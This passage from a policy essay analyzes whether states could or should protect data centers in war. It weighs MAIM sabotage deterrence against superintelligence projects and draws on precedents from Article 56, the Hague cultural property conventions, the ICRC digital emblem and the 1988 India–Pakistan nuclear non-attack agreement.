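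A country that joins may keep running its AI chips as long as inspectors can verify how the chips are used. MIRI's researchers describe this as an incentive to join and chose it over destroying the world's AI chips. But permission to operate a data center does not in itself include a promise that nobody will attack it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text with almost the same enforcement clauses, contains no such promise. A site that passes inspection is safer only because Article XII authorizes attacks only on violators. If two members went to war over a border, neither text would stop them from attacking each other's monitored data centers, and each would already have useful information about the targets. Under the companion text, members must register the location of each large group of AI chips and the type and number of chips, and update the register every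 90 days.

The companion text also defines violations broadly, presuming that unauthorized AI development above the training limit is aimed at superintelligence. An attacker would therefore not have to prove what the developers intended. This presumption makes sense if even a small chance of superintelligence is intolerable, but it means that a dispute over how many calculations a training run used could lead to a debate about whether to bomb the data center.

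Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the treaty as an illustration, so the omission may be an oversight. A clause protecting monitored sites would fit the rest of the text and give countries another reason to accept inspectors.

### Whether a rival could see the project in time

Deterrence of this kind works only if a state can tell when to act. Jason Ross Arnold gives several reasons to doubt that states can do this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and can't be seen in satellite images. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had developed for much less money than comparable American models.

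A government could also mistake harmless activity for a threat. In Arnold's example, the United States notices that China is stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages Chinese data centers, but China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Fear of such mistakes is also dangerous, because if each side thinks the other is about to attack, each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the most obvious warning sign, a large number of AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own. This has become harder to use as a boundary because companies are approaching it gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI coding agents may already be producing the early stages of self-reinforcing progress. Delaney warns that a country could expand its computing power and training runs a little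 at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise boundary. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison supports leaving threats vague, but it does not solve the problem of detection. A grid failure would be obvious, whereas rivals would have to discover automated research inside a company's servers before it succeeded.

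Estimates also differ on how much time a state would have to attack. David Abecassis, one of the draft agreement's four authors, has argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections give months to years. If Abecassis is right, a state would have to either attack much earlier, on weaker evidence, or not attack at all.

Proponents of MAIM also argue that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, even without it. This is true, but a government that has prepared plans to sabotage data centers can act on a mistake more quickly. Inspections would reduce this risk and provide most of what two states would need for an agreement not to attack data centers that pass.

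### Whether strikes would stop it

Destroying a data center would mainly delay a country's AI development, because its engineers would still have their knowledge and the owner may have copies of its models elsewhere. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly the country could replace its chips.

Suppose a country's total AI compute doubles every ten months, which is how fast Epoch AI found the power of the largest single site to be growing, and an attacker destroys 90% of that compute in one night. If the country kept installing new chips on its original schedule, it would return to its pre-attack total in just over nine months and reach four times that total only about three months later than it would have without the attack. The government could further shorten the delay for its leading AI project by giving it surviving chips from other users.

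This calculation favors the defender, since it assumes that chip factories keep working and that someone keeps paying for new data centers. Attacks on the factories could cause a much longer delay. But Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an attacker would be starting a different and much larger war. Attacking the factories would also cut off chips to companies and countries uninvolved in the project.

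Critics at the research organization RAND, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that giving up an AI program voluntarily is essentially as bad for a country as losing it to sabotage. A government that expects to lose its program either way might as well try to finish it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still be useful, because the country would have to spend heavily on defense and might switch to less dangerous methods. If it continued despite repeated warnings, other countries would at least know its intentions.

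That reply is reasonable, but it is a more modest claim than the name "mutual assured malfunction" suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja say they want to delay destabilizing projects for some years, until states can establish a more verifiable arrangement. A nine-month delay might be enough if the two governments were already close to a deal, but probably not if they first had to end the war that the strikes had started.

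### Whether anyone would attack a nuclear power

The United States and China, the leaders in AI, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a rival from doing something that looks harmless. Many leaders would regard superintelligence as science fiction until they saw it. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it became clear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

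The precedents that supporters cite are not close to an attack on a nuclear power's data centers. The draft agreement's commentary points to the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and the Security Council's sanctions did not stop its program. These cases suggest that states will use force against a weaker country's dangerous technology, but they are weak evidence of whether China would bomb a data center in Tennessee.

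Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will work as its supporters predict, assuming the United States is the country in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%.

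The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks and the United States does not back down (70% × 60% × 40%). On these numbers, sabotage leads to a confrontation that neither side will abandon in two cases for every three in which it forces a slowdown. The estimates are one researcher's judgment, and the attacks might be only cyberattacks.

Other critics doubt that states would have a strong enough reason to attack. In an earlier article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could widen a small gap very quickly. They also expect attitudes to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes may change, but governments came to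 accept mutual assured destruction after seeing what nuclear weapons did, whereas they would have to attack an AI project before anyone had seen a superintelligence.

### What happens when data centers are dispersed or hardened

A country that expects sabotage can disconnect its most important computers from the internet, build underground, or spread a training run over many sites. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, the step most likely to start a nuclear war.

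Hendrycks and Khoja respond that large data centers are difficult to put underground and that hardening them takes time and money, which would slow a country down in a race. This is a good argument for the next few years, but the threat of attack also gives governments a reason to pay for hardening. After the 2026 strikes, Russia's digital ministry proposed underground data centers and the UAE was considering them. Neither was responding to MAIM, but the same defenses would work against it.

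Better algorithms also make large sites less necessary. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's result after three years with about a twenty-seventh of the computation, perhaps at an unmonitored site. Partly for this reason, the draft would prohibit research into more efficient training and into methods for training across scattered sites. MAIM has no such prohibition, so it is likely to become less useful as AI improves.

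Delaney notes that people who prefer MAIM should want exposed, remote data centers, while those who prefer an American lead should want hardened ones and a credible promise of severe retaliation. A government that wants to protect ordinary customers from drone attacks would also choose hardened data centers. It would struggle to justify leaving a bank's servers vulnerable so that another country could destroy nearby AI chips.

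### Whether a treaty could serve both aims

MAIM conflicts with a ban on attacking data centers only for the small number of sites that could train the most advanced models. Most of the data centers whose loss would hurt civilians, such as those that support hospitals, payments and local internet services, contribute nothing to a superintelligence project. States could promise not to attack these without weakening MAIM.

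The difficulty is with sites that do both kinds of work. There would be fewer of them under the companion treaty, under which members should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as ordinary computers. However, its monitoring rules apply to any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, and many commercial data centers exceed that threshold. A treaty on attacks would need a higher one, or it would leave a large part of the cloud open to accusations.

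States could also ban only physical attacks on data centers and leave cyberattacks to existing law. That would keep the early stages of MAIM and remove the stage most likely to cause a war. But a cyberattack can also erase civilian data and shut down hospitals. And if AI projects became secure against hacking, supporters of MAIM would want to be able to threaten physical attacks again.

A simple exception for "prohibited AI projects" would work badly. States would have to agree on what was prohibited, which the United States and China have not done. They would also have to decide who judges whether a project is prohibited. If each state judged for itself, as under Article XII, an attacker could accuse any large AI data center of hiding a prohibited training run, just as Iran accused Amazon's sites of helping the US military.

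A better rule would make protection depend on inspection. States would promise not to attack a declared site while inspectors could confirm that it was complying. If they could not, the owner would have to turn off the chips. The companion treaty already requires this when monitoring fails, and it gives both sides a way to remove the danger without destroying anything. The site would lose its protection only if the owner refused to shut down by a deadline. Three versions of a ban would then treat the same sites differently:

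| Site | Ban without exceptions | Exception judged by each state | Protection tied to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and bank servers with few AI chips | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Large AI site that inspectors have cleared | Protected | Open to a rival's accusation | Protected |
| Declared site running a prohibited project | Protected | Open to attack | Open to attack if the owner refuses to shut down |
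| Secret AI site | Protected | Open to attack | Never gains protection |

Even if this protection were lost, a strike would be lawful only if the attacker had a justification under the UN Charter and obeyed the laws of war.

The inspection rule has weaknesses that careful wording cannot remove. The draft agreement requires consensus on the Executive Council to inspect a suspected site, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The companion treaty requires only a majority of a 15-member council, which is fairer but less likely to appeal to either country. If an intelligence recursion took only days, a government might not wait for inspectors and a deadline.

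A cleared site could also obey every limit on AI training and still be a military objective because of other work it runs. Inspectors would therefore have to look for military work as well as large training runs, or the owner would have to keep military work off the site.

These proposals would not have helped Amazon's customers in the Gulf, because Iran's attacks there were not meant to prevent superintelligence. States can negotiate protection for ordinary data centers now without settling the dispute over MAIM. But the United States and China would probably have to agree on limits for AI itself before either would give up the option of attacking the largest AI sites.

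## Special protection for dams, nuclear power stations and cultural sites

There are precedents for giving data centers more protection than the general rules on targeting provide. States have given such "special protection" to dams and nuclear power stations, because breaking them open could kill thousands of people, and to important monuments, museums and archives. The owner of a dam has to do very little to obtain this protection, while the owner of a cathedral has to apply for it and keep the army out.

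### What Article 56 protects

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I covers "dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations". The drafters deliberately kept this list short. Michael Schmitt's *Attacking Dams* (Lieber Institute, 2022) notes that several states tried and failed to add other sites, including oil storage facilities. Chemical factories are not on the list either, even if they contain highly poisonous substances. The article adds protection only when the dam or power station is a military objective, or has one on it or nearby, because Article 52 already bans attacks on civilian objects.

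Article 56 forbids an army to attack a listed site if the attack could release the water or radiation inside and cause "severe losses among the civilian population". It also forbids attacks on military objectives close to the site, such as a barracks below a dam, if the same could result. Unlike the ordinary proportionality rule, Article 56 does not let a commander weigh this harm against the military advantage.

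The protocol does not define "severe". The ICRC's commentary calls it a matter of common sense that depends on how many people live near the site and how close they are. The breaching of the Möhne and Eder dams by British bombers in 1943, which killed about 1,300 people, would clearly qualify, but flooding an empty valley would not. Only harm to people from the released water or radiation counts toward the threshold; the ordinary rules cover ruined property and deaths from the bombs themselves. The drafters also replaced "is likely to" with "may", which Schmitt interprets as covering any objectively foreseeable release.

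A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A dam or dike loses it only if its military support meets the same conditions and it is also being used for something other than its normal purpose. The ICRC's example is a road along the top of a dam that becomes an essential route for troops. Even when a site loses protection, the attacker must take all practical precautions against releasing the water or radiation. Article 56 also bans reprisals against these sites.

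The defender has lighter duties. It must try to avoid placing military objectives near the site, but it may station guards and anti-aircraft guns there. The enemy must not attack these as long as they only defend the site. The defender may also mark the site with three bright orange circles in a row, but the site is protected even without them.

The article also urges states to conclude further agreements to protect these sites. States had earlier rejected an ICRC suggestion to protect dams through immunity agreements, which they considered impractical, especially during a war. India and Pakistan later agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* describes their agreement as expanding the scope of Article 56.

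### Why the United States rejected it

In 1985, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against ratifying the protocol. Their *Review of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* recommended that the United States opt out of Article 56 if it ratified the rest. The Joint Chiefs complained that nobody knew what "severe" meant, and they read "may" as requiring the attacker to guarantee that no severe losses would follow.

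They also thought the exception for nuclear power stations ignored how electricity grids work. Many stations feed one network, so nobody can say which customer receives a given station's power. A reactor making plutonium for nuclear weapons would stay protected, because the exception concerns only electricity. Air defenses at a power station could also protect other targets nearby, yet the enemy would be forbidden to attack those defenses. It would be almost impossible to check whether a state was entitled to display the orange circles, since that depends on the state's own prediction of how many people would die.

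The objection about shared grids also applies to cloud computing. A cloud company can trace a workload to particular servers, which a power company cannot do with electricity, but an enemy cannot trace the workload. If a treaty on data centers copied the "regular, significant and direct" test, an attacker would have to guess whether a site met it.

The main American reason, as State Department lawyer Michael Matheson explained in 1987, was that the military wanted to remain free to attack parts of an enemy's power grid, including nuclear and hydroelectric stations. The United States was less concerned about Article 15 of Additional Protocol II, which bans the same attacks in civil wars even when the sites support military operations, because it didn't expect to need to attack such targets in those wars.

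Article 56 was only one of the Reagan administration's objections to the protocol. According to the National Security Archive, a research organization in Washington, the main one was to Article 1, which extends the protocol to some guerrilla wars. But the Pentagon still opposes Article 56 in its *Law of War Manual*. A government that insists on being able to bomb a hydroelectric station for its military value has a similar reason to keep the option of attacking data centers.

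### Article 56 in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol, so their war is the best test of Article 56. On June 6, 2023, the Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro River collapsed while Russian forces controlled it. The flood killed dozens of people by official counts, and probably many more. It also drained the reservoir that supplied cooling water to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Ukraine accused Russia of blowing up the dam from inside, and most of the public evidence supports this. Russia blamed Ukrainian shelling.

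If Russia did blow up the dam, it could argue that Article 56 did not apply. The article prohibits "attacks", and Schmitt explained sixteen months before the disaster that the drafters chose this word so that a state could still destroy its own dam to flood an invader's path. Russia could say that demolishing a structure it already held was not an attack either. This argument is weak because the dam belonged to Ukraine and the protocol's rules on attacks apply in occupied territory. The Fourth Geneva Convention also forbids an occupier to destroy property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. A treaty on data centers could avoid this dispute by banning their destruction as well as attacks on them. It would then cover an occupying army that wrecked the servers in a captured building.

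Russia captured the Zaporizhzhia plant in the first weeks of its 2022 invasion. Article 56 does not prohibit capture itself, and the Joint Chiefs had noted that infantry could lawfully try to take a nuclear power station. Nobody has destroyed a reactor since, and all six are in cold shutdown. But the plant still needs outside electricity to run its cooling pumps, and fighting repeatedly cuts the supply. Space War's *Strike cuts power to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuke plant* reported the 19th loss of outside power in June 2026, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported the 28th in November.

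The November outage began when the plant lost its only remaining external power line, reportedly because of military activity. Four emergency diesel generators started automatically. The staff later shut down two of them and turned off the heating to save fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimated that the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days. In October, drones had damaged transformers vital to the plant's outside power supply, according to *Series of drone attacks disrupt power supply near Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant* (Hourani, 2026).

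Article 56 protects poorly against this kind of danger. If a substation near the plant is a military objective, the article forbids a strike on it only if that strike may cause a release and severe losses. While the reactors are cold and the generators work, an attacker can argue that another strike on the substation would cause neither. But each strike leaves the plant less able to withstand the next failure. An agreement that protected a data center but judged each strike on its power supply separately would have the same weakness.

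Drones have also hit the plant itself. In August the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad reported three hits within a week, one of them in an area that stores spent nuclear fuel. On November 9 a drone killed an electrician on his way to work there. Katola (2026), in *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*, notes that Russia's state nuclear company blamed Ukraine but the IAEA named no attacker. When inspectors at the site don't say who launched a drone, the government responsible faces few political consequences.

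These attacks have not caused a major release of radiation, but it is hard to know how much Article 56 contributed to that. Radiation could contaminate territory and troops on both sides, so Russia and Ukraine would have reason to avoid a meltdown even without a treaty. They have no such reason to spare data centers, since Ukraine, for example, could burn Yandex's servers without physically endangering itself.

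### Why the strikes on Iran's enrichment sites fell outside it

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear program. The American strikes hit Natanz, Fordow and Esfahan, all of which Iran had declared to the IAEA and opened to its monitoring, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. None of the three governments is a party to the protocol, so Article 56 did not bind them.

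Article 56 would not have covered these sites anyway, because neither enrichment plants nor the research reactors at Esfahan generate electricity, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025) explains. Some lawyers regard the three kinds of site listed in the article as examples rather than a complete list, but the wording and the negotiating history count against that reading. Customary law still requires particular care in attacks on any installation with dangerous contents. The enrichment sites held uranium hexafluoride, which forms toxic compounds when it meets moisture, so the attackers had to take extra precautions.

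Iran's only operating nuclear power station, at Bushehr, does fit the wording. A provincial official said an American projectile struck its perimeter on July 9, 2026 (Xinhua, *Perimeter of Iran's Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant hit by U.S. projectile*, 2026). The next day, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency had not observed or confirmed a direct attack on the plant (Xinhua, *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable*, 2026). The unfinished plant at Darkhovin, which the United States struck later that month, presumably contained no fuel and so had no radioactive material to release.

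A treaty on AI data centers would need equally careful definitions. If it protected only operating sites, it would leave out the data center Sberbank was still building when Ukraine hit it. If it protected only sites with more than a certain amount of computing power, an attacker could instead attack the smaller ones that hospitals use.

### The failed attempt to protect all nuclear facilities

In the 1980s, diplomats tried to close the gap in legal protection for nuclear power stations. The Conference on Disarmament, the main international forum for negotiating arms control treaties, was discussing a ban on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Sweden argued that bombing a reactor could have the same effect, and wanted to ban that too. Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 made the proposal more urgent.

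The negotiators could not agree on whether to combine the ban on radiological weapons with the ban on attacking nuclear facilities. Some governments wanted to finish the ban on radiological weapons first, and considered attacks on power stations a matter for the laws of war. Others refused to accept one ban without the other. They also disagreed about whether to protect military nuclear facilities, and whether to cover every facility or only those large enough to cause mass destruction. The Conference decides by consensus, so these disputes blocked a treaty, and the talks lapsed in the early 1990s. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reports that the IAEA's General Conference also discussed a global ban, without success.

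Negotiators on data centers would have to decide whether to include military sites too. The nuclear diplomats could already rely on IAEA inspectors to check that a state was not diverting nuclear material from a declared civilian facility, but no international body inspects data centers. Inspection does not guarantee that a site will be safe from attack, though, as the 2025 strikes on Iran's monitored sites showed.

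### The 1954 Hague Convention

The 1954 Hague Convention, which protects cultural property in wartime, has more than 130 parties, including Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and the United States. They must not attack important cultural property or use it in ways that would expose it to attack. A state can set aside either duty only when "military necessity imperatively requires" it.

The convention also offers stronger "special protection" to a limited number of sites of very great importance, and to refuges where museums shelter their collections. Each must be at an "adequate distance" from large industrial centers and important military targets such as airfields, ports and main railway lines. The convention does not give this distance in kilometers. The state must also keep the site free of military use, which includes moving troops or equipment through it but not posting armed guards.

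A site too close to a military target can still qualify if the state promises not to use that target during a war. If the target is a port, railway station or airfield, the state must divert all traffic from it and prepare the diversion in peacetime. The site becomes immune from attack once UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, has entered it in an international register.

Few states have used the register. For decades it held little more than Vatican City and a few refuges, until Mexico added nine archaeological sites in 2015. The distance rule discouraged applications, since many great monuments stand in cities near railway stations and government buildings. Other parties could also object to a listing. When Cambodia applied to list Angkor in 1972, several governments objected because they did not recognize the Cambodian regime.

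A registered site can lose its immunity in two ways. If its owner uses it for military purposes, it loses immunity for as long as the violation lasts, though the enemy should, where possible, first ask the owner to stop. Without such a violation, the enemy can set the immunity aside only for "unavoidable military necessity", as determined by the commander of a division or larger force.

### The 1999 Second Protocol

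States adopted the Second Protocol after the wars in the former Yugoslavia, where forces had shelled the old town of Dubrovnik and destroyed the bridge at Mostar. It created "enhanced protection", which has no distance rule. To qualify, a site must be of the greatest importance for humanity, and domestic law must give it the highest level of protection. The state that controls it must also declare that it will not use the site for military purposes or to shield military sites.

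A committee of twelve states decides which sites to list. Other parties can object only on the grounds that a site fails the criteria for listing, and a four-fifths majority of the committee members voting can overrule an objection. This makes it harder to block a site for political reasons. A state at war can ask for provisional protection in an emergency.

An enhanced site loses its protection if the committee suspends or cancels the listing, or while its use makes it a military objective. In the second case, the enemy may attack only if no other feasible way exists to end that use. It must also warn the other side, allow a reasonable time to stop, and obtain an order from the highest operational level of command, unless it needs to act in immediate self-defense. The protocol makes it a crime to attack an enhanced site or to use one in support of military action, so an officer who hides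 missiles in a listed museum can be prosecuted.

### How cultural sites have fared

Before 2022, the committee had listed fewer than two dozen sites. It then gave provisional enhanced protection to 20 sites in Ukraine in September 2023 and to 34 in Lebanon in November 2024. Most countries had made little use of the list in peacetime, and the largest additions came after bombing had started.

The protection has not kept cultural sites safe. By 2025 UNESCO had verified damage to more than 500 in Ukraine and more than 100 in Gaza. These totals include deliberate and accidental damage, and most of the sites had only general protection. But Saint Sophia Cathedral in Kyiv was on the enhanced list when a Russian attack damaged it in June 2025. Russia has not joined the Second Protocol, so the listing added obligations for Ukraine but not for Russia. The United States has not joined either, nor has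 Israel, which left Lebanon in a similar position, although a ceasefire began nine days after the committee's decision.

Courts have punished some attackers. In 2016 the International Criminal Court sentenced Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi to nine years in prison for helping to destroy mausoleums in Timbuktu, Mali. The case relied on the court's own statute and did not require the mausoleums to be listed. Al-Mahdi also belonged to an armed group that had proudly filmed the destruction, which made his guilt easier to prove than guilt for an anonymous drone attack would be.

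### The digital emblem

Special protection depends partly on attackers recognizing that a target is protected. Ambulances carry a red cross, red crescent or red crystal, and cultural sites can display a blue shield. The ICRC is developing an equivalent for computer systems, so that a hacker who reaches a hospital's server will find a standardized signal that the laws of war protect it.

*IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, by D'Cunha and Vignati, describes the features the ICRC wants in a digital emblem. No central body would issue the emblem or approve each use, just as none does for the physical red cross. An attacker could check for it without alerting the server's owner. Otherwise armies would avoid checking, because it would reveal that they were preparing an operation.

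The emblem is still at the design stage. In October 2024 the Red Cross and Red Crescent conference encouraged the ICRC to keep consulting states about it. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, began work in July 2025. The group has to decide how to attach an emblem to a system and how others will find the emblem. As of January 2026 it had not finished the standard. Once the standard is finished, the ICRC intends to discuss with states how to write the emblem into law, perhaps by amending an existing treaty.

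The emblem would not create new protection, because medical services are already protected. Armies must "respect and protect" them, which requires more than not attacking them. D'Cunha and Vignati argue that deleting or encrypting patient records is therefore illegal whether or not data counts as an "object". A bank's records do not have this extra protection.

In a shared data center, the emblem could mark the hospital's servers and leave the army's unmarked, which an orange sign on the roof could not do. This would help hackers avoid the hospital's servers, but a missile would destroy both. The emblem might still affect the decision to fire, because an army that could find medical emblems on a site's systems without being noticed would struggle to claim afterwards that it could not have foreseen the harm to patients. But the army would have to link the emblems to a particular building,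 which is difficult when cloud companies move workloads between sites.

### What carries over to data centers

Article 56 protects dams and nuclear power stations because attacks on them can release floods or radiation over a whole region. A burning data center may endanger its staff and neighbors, but it does not pose that regional danger. Its destruction harms most people indirectly, through the services they lose. Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *Strengthening the protection of civilian infrastructure in armed conflict*, points out that losing services such as water and electricity can eventually cause far more deaths than the initial attack.

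That is a good argument for counting indirect harm, but states did not accept it as a basis for Article 56. A coal-fired power station is outside the article even if hospitals depend on it, and a data center resembles a coal-fired power station more than it resembles a dam. Its owner can also reduce the harm in advance by keeping a working backup elsewhere, whereas a backup would not protect people living below a dam from a flood.

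Article 56 is more useful as a source of wording. In the invented data center discussed earlier, 200 of 10,000 servers select missile targets. Many lawyers would consider the whole building a military objective under existing law. A rule copied from the exception for nuclear power stations would also require the military use to be regular, significant and direct, and bombing to be the only feasible way to end it. The targeting software might well meet the first condition, but the enemy could not bomb the building if a cyber operation would stop the software, or if the army would just switch to its second site.

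The Hague system is a better model for the agreement as a whole, because it makes protection conditional on keeping the armed forces out. Several of its terms would suit data centers:

| Term | Source | What it would mean for a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion prepared in peacetime | 1954 convention | The operator has another site ready to take military workloads when war begins |
| Declaration of non-military use | Second Protocol | The host government promises that no armed force will use the site |
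| Warning and time to stop | Second Protocol | The enemy reports suspected military use and waits before striking |
| Liability for misuse | Second Protocol | Officials who put military work on a listed site can face prosecution |

The distance rule is not worth copying, because it would exclude from protection the Yandex data center inside a machine-tool plant, the Kyiv data centers in city office buildings, and many others whose customers have no say in where the servers are.

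Even the better terms would be harder for data center owners to meet than for museums. A museum rarely loses revenue by refusing military use, but a cloud company would have to refuse military contracts at every listed site, and an army might lose computing it could not replace. Amazon and Microsoft could manage this fairly easily in the United States, where they already run separate regions for the Pentagon. A small country with one commercial cloud region would have to build its army a data center, send military computing abroad or leave the region off the list.

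An enemy would also give up more by agreeing to spare data centers than by agreeing to spare cultural sites. Destroying a cathedral seldom helps win a war, so most armies lose little by promising not to do it. But payments, communications and industry depend on data centers, and attackers in 2026 valued them as targets for retaliation even where nobody had shown a military use. Declaring that a data center has no military use would not remove that motive.

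Soldiers occupying a cathedral are also easier to detect than an army renting servers, so a declaration about a data center would need some verification. The first sites listed would probably be ones where the declaration is easy to make and easy to believe, such as a data center that a national health service owns and does not share.

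## The 1988 India–Pakistan agreement not to attack nuclear facilities

India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, including the plants that make material for bombs. Their two-page agreement has remained in force through several rounds of fighting. It is the closest precedent for a promise between two hostile states not to attack each other's data centers. Unlike Article 56, it makes no exception for sites that help the military.

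### Fears of a strike on Kahuta

In the early 1980s Pakistan was enriching uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and that year the Indian Air Force studied whether it could attack Kahuta, according to Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta*. A CIA paper from September 1981 said conditions might soon be right for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi to start a military confrontation as cover for destroying Pakistan's nuclear facilities, according to The Express Tribune's *Indira Gandhi considered military strike on Pakistan's nuclear sites*. This was an American guess about her intentions and doesn't show that she had decided to attack. Dawn reports that the journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark claim India and Israel planned a joint raid in 1983–84 and gave it up when the CIA warned Pakistan.

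In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, told his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to an attack on its nuclear facilities by striking those in Mumbai, according to Mehmood. Pakistan was also receiving American F-16 fighters. Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, write that India feared these aircraft could reach its nuclear sites.

On December 17, 1985, India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Their officials negotiated the text of an agreement in three rounds of talks between 1986 and 1988. Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contacts about how the agreement was working. India suspected that the clause would lead to inspections, which Pakistan had long proposed, and Pakistan eventually dropped the clause.

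The two foreign secretaries signed the agreement in Islamabad on December 31, 1988, during a summit between Gandhi and Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto. It entered into force on January 27, 1991, and the governments exchanged their first lists of facilities on January 1, 1992.

### What the text says

Article I requires each country to refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly, any action" aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear facility in the other. "Any action" is broader than "attack" and would include sabotage by secret agents. It probably includes hacking that damages equipment, although Mehmood recommends a separate understanding to make this clear. The ban on encouraging or participating means India could not, for example, lend Israel an airfield for a raid on Kahuta.

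The agreement's definition of a nuclear facility covers power and research reactors, and plants that make fuel, enrich uranium, separate isotopes or reprocess used fuel. It also covers any other installation with nuclear fuel or materials, and any store of significant quantities of radioactive material. It does not distinguish civilian sites from military ones. Article 56 did not cover the Iranian enrichment plants that the United States and Israel bombed in 2025, but an agreement like this one would have.

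Article II requires each government to tell the other the latitude and longitude of its facilities every January 1, and whenever there is a change. Article III, the last, deals with ratification. The agreement provides for no inspections, dispute settlement or penalties, and it sets no duration or withdrawal procedure. Akhtar and Neog consider this narrowness critical to its success. The dropped clause on regular contacts supports their view, since even a duty to meet worried India.

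### The record since 1988

Neither country is known to have deliberately attacked the other's nuclear facilities since they signed the agreement. They fought around Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, both countries massed troops along the border for months, but they still exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities on January 1, 2002. In 2019 India bombed what it called a militant camp at Balakot in Pakistan, and air combat and threats of missile strikes followed.

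The fighting in May 2025 was a harder test of the agreement. After gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India retaliated with air strikes. Over four days, the two countries launched missiles deep into each other's territory for the first time since both became nuclear powers, according to the International Crisis Group (2025). The IAEA said afterwards that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation (The Week, *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA*, 2025).

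It remains disputed whether India struck the Kirana Hills, an area linked to Pakistan's nuclear program near the Sargodha air base. Social media users claimed it had, but Air Marshal A.K. Bharti denied it on May 12, 2025, and said India hadn't known of any nuclear installation there, according to The Wire. In August 2026, however, Anil Chauhan, by then retired as India's top military officer, said India had sent loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, to look for radars around Sargodha. One found nothing and "must have come and hit one of those hills", he said (The Week, 2026).

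The Week reported two days later that Pakistan had rejected Chauhan's account and said the fighting had compromised none of its strategic assets or sensitive infrastructure. Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian general, agreed that India had not meant to hit the hills but said that something had hit them "very, very accurately", according to Prokerala's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026). It would be surprising for a drone that had run out of fuel to hit them that accurately.

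If Chauhan is right, India did not break the agreement, because Article I bans only actions "aimed at" causing damage. It is also unclear whether the drone hit anything the agreement covers. But the two countries had no agreed way to investigate, and the Indian explanation came 15 months later, at a public talk. A mistake like this could have been much more dangerous if Pakistan had believed India was trying to destroy its nuclear weapons.

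India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on January 1, 2026, as Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) confirmed. It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

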